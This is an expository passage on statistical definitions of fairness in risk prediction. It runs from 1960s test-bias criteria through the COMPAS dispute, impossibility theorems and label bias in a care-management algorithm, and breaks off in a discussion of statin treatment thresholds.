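Cleary had trouble finding data. Administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and some colleges had too few to analyse. Most kept no record of race. At two of the three colleges she studied, two people independently judged each student's race from identification photographs. At one of these, a third person resolved disagreements, and Cleary checked the result against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. She also drew a sample of white students matched to the Black students by curriculum and year, in case the groups' grades differed only because they took different courses.

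At the two colleges in the east, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students. At the third, in the southwest, the common line overpredicted Black students' grades, so by her definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favour. The evidence for no difference was weak, since one of the eastern colleges had only 148 Black students among about 10,000, and the report's abstract warns against general conclusions. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that later, larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

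Cleary's definition includes the direction of the error, unlike the χ² figures in the Framingham study. She thought "unfair" fitted best when predictions were too low, because applicants might then lose a place.

### Thorndike, Cole and Darlington

Cleary's critics objected that a test could meet her criterion and still shut out many capable members of a lower-scoring group. In an invented example, each applicant's score is an accurate probability of succeeding at college, and the college admits everyone above 50%.

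| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 70% chance of success | 600 | 300 |
| Applicants with a 30% chance of success | 400 | 700 |
| Applicants who would succeed | 540 | 420 |
| Applicants admitted | 600 | 300 |
| Admitted applicants who would succeed | 420 | 210 |

Cleary would find no bias here, since a score means the same in both groups. Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of applicants admitted to applicants who would succeed should be the same in every group. That ratio is 1.11 in group 1 and 0.71 in group 2, so by his standard the college treats group 2 unfairly. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of admission in every group. Here the college admits 78% of them in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Machine learning researchers reintroduced Cole's criterion in 2016 as "equality of opportunity".

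To satisfy Thorndike, the college would have to admit 467 applicants from group 2, including 167 with a 30% chance of success, while rejecting all 400 applicants from group 1 with the same chance. Thorndike accepted such unequal cut-offs because he thought fairness depended on how a college used a test, not on the test alone. He wrote that his definition and Cleary's would always conflict. He also questioned the assumption that college grades were an unbiased measure of success. Without that assumption, neither Cleary's comparison nor his own means much.

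Richard Darlington made the conflict precise in 1971 by restating the definitions as correlations. Let ρ(A,Y) be the correlation between group and outcome, ρ(R,Y) between score and outcome, and ρ(A,R) between group and score.

- Cleary's definition requires ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y).
- Thorndike's requires ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y).
- If the score is to be unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome, ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y).
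- If the score is to be unrelated to the group altogether, ρ(A,R) = 0.

Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2, the value Darlington used in his graph, and the correlation between score and outcome is 0.5. The four definitions then require a correlation between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Cleary's definition requires the largest difference in scores between groups, and this difference grows as the test gets worse at predicting.

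Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts the outcome perfectly (ρ(R,Y) = 1) or the outcome is uncorrelated with the group (ρ(A,Y) = 0). His first and third formulas, the correlational versions of sufficiency and separation, agree only under the same two conditions. Hutchinson and Mitchell think these formulas match sufficiency and separation only when the variables are normally distributed.

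Work on definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976. By then several participants had concluded that choosing between them depended on values, which statistics could not supply. In 2001, Cole wrote that the field had never agreed on a method for deciding whether a test was fair.

### Both sides of the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 for a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The company Northpointe developed it, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a defendant as flagged if the score was 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk. The outcome is a new arrest within two years, which is not quite the same as a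 new crime.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
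| New arrest, among those not flagged | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been flagged as higher risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive parity, and that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at roughly the same rate. Other researchers defended COMPAS by arguing that it was calibrated by race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked ProPublica's data and found that COMPAS approximately satisfied both predictive parity and calibration.

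The last row of the table supports Northpointe less well, because unflagged Black defendants were rearrested more often than unflagged white defendants. The gap of six percentage points is too large to be due to chance. A calibrated score could still produce it if Black defendants below the cut-off mostly scored 3 or 4 and white defendants mostly scored 1 or 2.

COMPAS roughly met sufficiency for race but clearly failed it for sex, a comparison that attracted less attention. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) plotted the same data by sex. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

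*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it did change the predictive values, which depend on the mix of outcomes. Recruiting extra patients with the disease has the same effect in a medical study.

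### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that with different base rates, predictive parity rules out equal error rates. Take n people, of whom a fraction p have the event. The flag catches a fraction 1 − FNR of those, where FNR is the false negative rate, so there are np(1 − FNR) true positives. If the positive predictive value is PPV, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives on average. Dividing the number of false positives by the n(1 − p) people without the event gives the false positive rate:

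FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but the base rate p is not, FPR must differ. For example, a clinical flag might have a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. Among 1,000 patients with a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 240 of the 300 who have the event and wrongly flags 240 of the 700 who do not, an FPR of 34%. Among 1,000 patients with a base rate of 10%, it correctly flags 80 of 100 and wrongly flags 80 of 900, an FPR of 9%.

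A hospital could equalise the false positive rates only by creating another difference between the groups. If it kept the PPV at 0.5 and cut the first group's false positive rate to 9%, the flag would miss 79% of that group's events, compared with 20% in the second group. If it instead raised the second group's false positive rate to 34% and still missed 20% of events in both groups, only 21% of flagged patients in the second group would have the event, compared with 50% in the first.

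The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants. The first factor in the formula, the odds of a new arrest, was 1.63 times as high for them. The second was 0.85 times as high, which narrowed the gap slightly, and the third was 1.38 times as high because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Unequal base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but they did not determine this split between false positives and false negatives.

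Courts could equalise false positive rates by setting a separate risk threshold for each race. A court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove that separate thresholds are the best way to equalise the rates if the aim is to prevent violent crime without detaining too many people. Without the fairness constraint, the best rule is a single threshold for everyone.

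Whether the imbalance matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. If the sentence were 12 months longer, the gap of 21 percentage points in false positive rates would add an average of about two and a half months to the sentences of Black defendants who do not reoffend. But she notes that some scores are used to direct help to people at high risk. Medical flags often work that way, and then the patients most likely to lose out are those the score misses.

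### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result applies to a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for the score itself. They asked for three things:

- calibration within each group
- the same average score in every group among people who have the event
- the same average score in every group among people who do not.

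They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if every outcome can be predicted perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. These are the same two exceptions that Darlington gave.

The proof takes a few lines; Eike Petersen gives a version of it in a blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*. Let x₁ be the average score of people who have the event and x₀ the average score of people who do not. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate p, so

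p = p × x₁ + (1 − p) × x₀ = x₀ + p(x₁ − x₀).

If a second group has base rate q and the same x₁ and x₀, then subtracting its equation from this one gives p − q = (p − q)(x₁ − x₀). So either p = q or x₁ − x₀ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a difference of 1 means that everyone who has the event scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

The right-hand side of that equation also shows how a score with equal averages but imperfect predictions can misestimate risk. Suppose that, in both groups, scores average 50% among people with the event and 10% among people without it. If the base rates are 30% and 10%, the groups' average scores are 22% and 14%. The score therefore underestimates risk by eight percentage points in the first group and overestimates it by four in the second.

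Kleinberg and colleagues show that relaxing the three conditions to near-calibration and nearly equal averages does not help much. A score can meet even the looser conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, which is true of few diseases. The authors do not say which condition to give up, a question that later divided both philosophers and the doctors who set treatment thresholds.

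### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

These theorems allow a score to be calibrated in each group while the flag based on it has equal error rates, because they concern two conditions on the same thing, either the score or the flag. Many readers took them to mean that a calibrated score must produce unequal error rates, which Petersen and colleagues call a misconception.

Petersen's blog post gives an example with 50 people in each group. In group 1, 40 people have the outcome; in group 2, 10 do. A flag catches all of them, along with 2 of the 10 others in group 1 and 8 of the 40 others in group 2, so both groups have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 20%. Each flagged person is then given a score equal to the share of flagged people in their group who have the outcome, which is 40/42 (95%) in group 1 and 10/18 (56%) in group 2. Everyone else scores zero.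 The score is calibrated in both groups, and a single threshold of 50% reproduces the flag.

Separation still fails, because people with the outcome receive scores of 95% in one group and 56% in the other. The error rates are equal only because they don't depend on how far above the threshold a score lies. Predictive parity fails too, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a flag can come from a calibrated score with threshold t if, in every group, at least a fraction t of flagged people have the event and less than a fraction t of the others do. The clinical flag above, with error rates of 34% and 20% in both groups, meets this condition at a threshold of 15%, because flagged patients have risks of 50% and 21% in the two groups and unflagged patients about 12% and 3%. It fails at a threshold of 25%, because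 flagged patients in the second group have an average risk of only 21%, so no calibrated score could put them all above 25%.

Such scores rarely occur naturally. Petersen points out that an ordinary score would need the same trade-off between true and false positives in both groups at the chosen threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar produce such scores by altering an accurate score, partly at random, while keeping it calibrated. They did this with COMPAS and removed the racial gap in error rates.

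They also simulated a lender who wanted creditworthy applicants to have equal chances of a loan whatever their education. Their method raised the approval rate for creditworthy applicants with less education from 66% to 73% and lowered it for those with more education from 80% to 73%, while the lender's losses rose by about 3%. That increase is modest in lending, but in a hospital the same method would replace some patients' best available risk estimates with worse ones.

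### Sufficiency as a by-product of accuracy

The census example in the first section met sufficiency without anyone asking it to. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, explain why this is common. They compare a score with the best possible one, which uses all the predictors and also the group. The excess loss is how much worse the score's average prediction error is than that of the best possible score. For squared error, they prove that

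average sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss),

where the sufficiency gap is the difference between the outcome rate among everyone with a given score and the rate among people with that score in one group. An excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees an average gap of at most four percentage points. The same bound holds for the average calibration error within groups. A model that someone trains only to be accurate will therefore approach sufficiency if it gets close to the best possible accuracy.

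The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a fraction π of the population, the bound is 2 × √(excess loss/π). With the same excess loss of 0.0001, the bound is about 6 percentage points for a group that is a tenth of the population and 20 points for one that is a hundredth. The guarantee is also weak if the model is too simple, or if group membership matters to the outcome but cannot be inferred from the predictors, as with Framingham's equations in Honolulu.

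Liu and colleagues also prove that when base rates differ, a score close to the best possible one must violate separation, by an amount that depends on the base rates and on how unpredictable the outcome is. In experiments on census data and the Broward County records, ordinary training produced scores that nearly satisfied sufficiency for many groupings, even when group membership was not an input to the model. They conclude that anyone satisfied with calibration as a fairness criterion should also be comfortable with unconstrained machine learning.

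### Calibrated but coarse

Making a risk score more accurate tends to bring it closer to sufficiency, but a score can satisfy sufficiency without being accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that someone who wants to discriminate can exploit this by discarding information. Their example is a bank that judges applicants only by where they live, much as American banks did in the illegal practice of redlining.

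Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a default risk below 10%. In one neighbourhood every applicant has a 5% risk. In the other, half have a 5% risk and half a 35% risk, for an average of 20%. Income and credit history distinguish the two halves, but the bank ignores them and scores everyone at their neighbourhood's average. If Black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated for both groups. But if 900 of 1,000 Black applicants live in the second neighbourhood, compared with 200 of 1,000 white applicants, the bank refuses 450 Black and 100 white applicants whose real risk is 5%.

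Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a developer can produce the same effect by carelessly leaving out an important predictor. A clinical score could have this effect if it omitted a blood test that distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients mainly in one group.

Reporting discrimination in the statistical sense (how well a score ranks people by risk) for each group would make the bank's score look suspicious. Its C statistic is about 0.54 among Black applicants and 0.66 among white ones. With income and credit history included, the figures would be about 0.75 and 0.68. Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar drop in the Broward County data when they deliberately blurred Black defendants' estimated risks of violent reoffending, by giving low-risk and high-risk people their shared average. This eventually made false positive rates equal across races, so the blurred score would have passed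 an audit of calibration and false positive rates alone, even though the C statistic for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57.

But a low C statistic does not show that anyone has withheld information. The outcome may be harder to predict in that group, or the group's members may have similar risks. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs a better model for comparison, such as the local models that the Framingham researchers fitted. Even that comparison could not reveal a useful predictor that both models lacked. Similar C statistics do not prove good faith either, since a developer could discard equally useful information about both groups.

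Measures of discrimination are also poor at detecting manipulated categories. Many scores reach their users as "low", "medium" or "high". Corbett-Davies and Goel show that someone could choose different cut-offs for each group so that each category has the same outcome rate in both. The categories then satisfy sufficiency, but some people in one group count as high risk while equally risky people in the other do not. Since the order of risks within each group stays the same, the C statistics change only as much as they would with any three categories. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that nobody can detect manipulation of a calibrated score from the scores and outcomes alone. To find it, an auditor needs the original risk estimates or the patient data to make new ones.

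## A care-management algorithm accurate on cost and wrong on illness

College grades and new arrests, the outcomes in the disputes over admission tests and COMPAS, are imperfect measures of success and crime. If the recorded outcome is wrong for one group, a score can satisfy sufficiency and still mislead about that group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this problem, which affected millions of American patients, in a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

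The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems try to pick the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems applied commercial risk scores of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

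The study used data from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. Each year the algorithm computed a score for every patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital sent primary care doctors information about their patients above the 55th percentile and asked the doctors to consider enrolment. The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black (11,929 patient-years) with 43,539 who identified as white (88,080 patient-years). All of them had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the results.

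### One score, two outcomes

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score with a condition close to sufficiency:

E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black].

This is Cleary's condition for an unbiased test, with cost or illness in place of college grades.

They first took Y to be the patient's total medical cost in the year the score was meant to predict. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. These differences are 3% to 4%, so the score was roughly calibrated across race.

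Then they took Y to be the number of chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure, that were active in the same year. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients were also sicker by the measures of severity. At a given score, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than white patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier studies, the researchers calculated that differences of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

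Black patients were sicker overall than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2. They also made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off but only 11.9% of the sample. An auditor who wanted equal selection rates, as independence requires, might have concluded that the programme favoured Black patients rather than disadvantaging them.

### Why equal costs meant unequal illness

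The developers had trained the algorithm to predict total medical cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They do, but care for Black patients cost less than care for equally sick white patients. The average difference was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

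Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments because of transport, work or childcare, even with insurance. Trust and doctors' behaviour may matter too. The researchers cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

An invented example shows why the score could not pass both tests. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for an equally ill Black patient. A score that predicts cost perfectly will be $12,000 both for white patients with four conditions and for Black patients with five, so it fails on illness. A score that predicts the number of conditions perfectly fails on cost, because white patients with five conditions cost $15,000 and Black patients with five cost $12,000.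 Less accurate scores have the same problem, because at any score the average cost is $3,000 times the average number of conditions for white patients and $2,400 times that average for Black patients. The two groups can therefore match on both cost and illness only if nobody with that score has a chronic condition.

### Who would get a place

To estimate how many Black patients the programme had missed, the researchers simulated closing the gap in illness. They replaced a white patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. If 3% of all patients qualify, the proportion of Black patients who qualify rises from about 4.5% to 12%, while the proportion of white patients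 who qualify falls from about 2.8% to 1.8%.

A real algorithm would probably not achieve 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict from the previous year's data. The swaps also replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white ones.

A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, without using race, to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. Using data they had kept out of training, they looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score.

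| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients selected by the first and third algorithms accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs. A hospital comparing them on that measure would have had little reason to prefer either, yet Black patients made up nearly twice as large a share of those the third selected. The higher share does not prove that conditions are the better outcome to predict, because that depends on whether the programme exists to treat illness or to reduce spending.

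Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random enrolment at the same rate within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, examined where the errors fell, using synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, against an actual average of 1.36, but they underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because the score underestimated illness in patients of both races who had hypertension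 and many earlier conditions. This group accounted for 49% of Black patient-years, compared with 33% of white ones. Even within the group, the underestimate was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients.

When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on conditions, the overall racial gap shrank to 0.13. A similar model trained on cost also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that had not come up in the dispute over race.

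### What a test on cost cannot reveal

Anyone who checked the original score only against cost would have approved it, and more cost data would have made them more confident. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would also have passed conventional validity checks, since cost reliably measures how much care people use. Machine learning researchers call this problem label bias, where the "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

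Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, define it in terms of sufficiency. A recorded outcome is biased if even the best possible prediction of it, using all the predictors and the group, fails sufficiency for the outcome of real interest. They also give a simpler condition for records that are a consequence of the true outcome, as cost is of illness. Such a record is unbiased if

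recorded outcome ⊥ A | true outcome.

The condition requires equally ill people to have the same distribution of costs in every group, and the $1,801 gap violates it. When a record meets the condition, a score that fails sufficiency on the record must also fail it on the true outcome. Passing on the record is weaker evidence about the true outcome, because random errors in the record can hide a real difference between groups.

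Mhasawade and colleagues also showed that correcting a score against a biased record can do harm. They used the same synthetic data to train a model to predict cost without using race. At a given score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model made costs roughly equal but widened the gap in conditions, because the model now accounted for Black patients' lower costs and gave them lower scores.

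The similar correction that D'Agostino and colleagues made for Japanese American men made sense because their score predicted heart attacks and coronary deaths, which doctors wanted to prevent. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a playbook by Obermeyer's team that also makes the use of race depend on the outcome. Race may improve the prediction of the right target, but if the target is a biased substitute, the result will be biased whatever the inputs. Obermeyer's team adds that algorithms with the wrong target are "far more common" than those that have the right target but predict it poorly for underserved groups.

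Liu and colleagues' theorem linking accuracy to sufficiency applies to whichever outcome the developer recorded, so label bias also limits the reassurance it offers. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained simple and complex models on future cost and checked how well they identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving out some predictors made the selection both more accurate and more equitable. That can happen if a predictor mostly reflects how easily a patient gets care, because it then helps predict spending but misleads about illness. In the redlining example, by contrast, the bank did harm by leaving predictors out.

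### Endpoints in medicine and labels in machine learning

In many heart studies, a committee of doctors verifies outcomes, called endpoints, by checking the records of each suspected event against written criteria, ideally without knowing the patient's risk score. This practice, called adjudication, catches wrong or inconsistent diagnoses. It would not have helped here, because even correct costs can be a poor measure of need. It also cannot catch heart attacks that were never recorded.

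Researchers also have to decide which events to count, which adjudication does not settle. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, point out that the Framingham score left out heart failure, which was more common among Black people than among other groups. They argue that this omission can produce label bias when doctors use coronary events as a proxy for overall cardiovascular risk. The Framingham score's good result for Black participants therefore depends on the choice of endpoint, just as the care-management score's good result depends on using cost as the endpoint.

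Their review also discusses models that help doctors choose whom to screen for lung cancer. Some predict a person's chance of getting the disease, and another predicts how many years of life screening would add. Years added seems closer to what patients want. But Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. The second kind of model could therefore give Black patients lower priority for screening because of disadvantages they already have.

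Medicine's theory of surrogate outcomes comes closest to the idea of label bias. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as blood pressure might for strokes in a drug trial. It is valid if, among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the later outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues note the similarity to their own condition for a recorded outcome that comes before the true one:

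true outcome ⊥ A | recorded outcome.

Replacing the treatment with the patient's group gives the sufficiency condition again, except that it applies to the record instead of the score. A surrogate that is valid for judging a drug may still fail this test, for example if the same blood pressure leads to more strokes in one group than in another.

### Objections to counting conditions

The number of chronic conditions may itself be a biased measure. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests it as a natural alternative to cost, but warns that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. People who seldom see a doctor also get fewer diagnoses. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimated risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

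This objection probably strengthens the main finding of the 2019 study. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is larger than one condition. Black patients were also sicker at the same score when measured by blood pressure and laboratory results, which do not depend on a diagnosis code, although someone still has to order a laboratory test.

The objection is more serious for the proposed remedy, because an algorithm trained on recorded conditions will give low scores to people with undiagnosed illnesses. Even the 26.7% share of Black patients may therefore be too low. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) tries to correct for unequal care in a model of heart failure. The model estimated that Black patients had more severe disease than white patients, and ignoring the disparities in care changed the estimated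 severity for every racial and ethnic group.

Another objection is that the sickest patients may not benefit most. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat the score as an attempt to measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which nobody can observe directly. Using cost to estimate benefit assumes that patients with greater needs benefit more, and that patients who cost more have greater needs. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the second assumption fails when comparing Black and white patients, but they kept the first. An extra nurse might do little for a patient with very advanced disease but keep a less ill patient out of hospital.

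A better record of illness would not solve this problem. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that the real target may be counterfactual, such as how ill a patient would become under different circumstances. Estimating benefit means comparing what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme, and the records contain only one of these. (The programme could also have distorted the comparison by improving the health of those it enrolled, but Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect.)

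Their results for avoidable cost partly answer this. They argue that care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and does not reduce costs overall. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to what the programme can change. Black patients made up 21.0% of those selected by the algorithm trained on avoidable cost, compared with 14.1% for the one trained on total cost. So the conclusion that the total-cost algorithm selects too few Black patients does not depend on counting conditions, although the size of the shortfall does.

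*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) examined whether the hospital could have reduced the racial disparity without making the predictions less accurate. Its main analysis, which measured accuracy by the number of chronic illnesses, found that the hospital could have. The result held whether the researchers counted illnesses in the year of enrolment or the year after, but not under an alternative set of criteria.

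### After the study

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, they replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. These figures come from a trial version. The researchers wrote that they hoped to include the improvements in a future round of development, so the 84% reduction does not show what hospitals later used.

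The study did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators soon identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to the insurer UnitedHealth Group. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that they told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most in selection. The first point was true and undisputed. The second fits poorly with the enrolment figures, in which doctors' choices barely changed the share of Black patients.

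Predicting cost was standard across the industry. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the society, eight large insurers and two hospitals declined to comment on the study.

Under later guidance, developers should examine the outcome before they build the model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for models that predict hospital readmission, includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate substitute for patients' health outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a statistical method for choosing the least biased of several available outcomes and tests it on total cost,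 avoidable cost and chronic conditions in a sample of 1,024 patients. This method can only choose among recorded outcomes. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open whether anyone can detect a biased outcome without an unbiased one to compare it with.

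## Statin treatment thresholds and the demand for equal error rates

Doctors want to prevent heart attacks and strokes, so a score that predicts them avoids the main fault of the care-management algorithm, which predicted cost. Researchers have instead argued about which statistical test US heart-risk scores should pass. Some want calibration in every group, because guidelines tie treatment to fixed levels of risk. Others have trained scores to have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, as separation requires.

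### From ten-year risk to a prescription

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013. The equations estimate the chance that someone without cardiovascular disease will have a heart attack or stroke, or die of coronary disease, within ten years. Their developers used four community studies with more than 24,000 participants aged 40 to 79, according to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*. The inputs are age, total and HDL cholesterol, blood pressure and its treatment, diabetes and smoking. There are separate equations for Black women, white women, Black men and white men, and in practice doctors use the white equations for everyone who is not Black. The equations replaced the Framingham score because its data came only from white people and it covered only coronary disease, according to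 *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine*.

The 2013 guidelines also changed who should be offered statins, which lower cholesterol. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* explains that the US threshold changed from a 20% ten-year risk of coronary disease to a 7.5% risk of the broader outcome. Under the 2019 version, doctors should consider a moderate- or high-intensity statin for patients above 7.5% and a high-intensity one for those above 20%. Patients between 5% and 7.5% may get a statin in some circumstances. *Statin Treatment in Specific Patient Groups* reports that the 2013 rules made nearly half of US adults eligible, including up to 87% of men aged 60 to 75. These equations and thresholds remained in US guidelines until March 2026, when a new score called PREVENT replaced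 them, as Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

Agata Foryciarz and colleagues examined the origin of the 7.5% threshold in a 2022 study, the subject of Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022). The guideline committee had compared the number of people who must take a statin for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke with the number who must take it to cause one extra case of diabetes. At a risk of 7.5%, the second number was larger for both moderate and high doses, so statins would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than they would cause cases of diabetes. If the committee had set the threshold where the two numbers were equal, it would have been about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for high ones. The committee therefore chose 7.5% by expert judgement rather than by calculating an optimum.

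### What a wrong score does to the threshold

The guidelines assume that a statin lowers everyone's risk by a similar proportion, so people at higher risk gain more. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the reduction at 27.5% over ten years for a moderate-intensity statin. At that rate, treating 1,000 people prevents about 21 of 75 expected events if their real risk is 7.5%, but only about 14 of 50 if it is 5%, while exposing the same number of people to side effects.

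A miscalibrated score changes the actual risk at which treatment starts. Suppose a score is accurate in one group, 50% too high in a second, and 25% too low in a third.

| | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Score of a patient whose real risk is 8% | Statin under the 7.5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score accurate | 7.5% | 8% | Yes |
| Score 1.5 times the real risk | 5% | 12% | Yes |
| Score 0.75 times the real risk | 10% | 6% | No |

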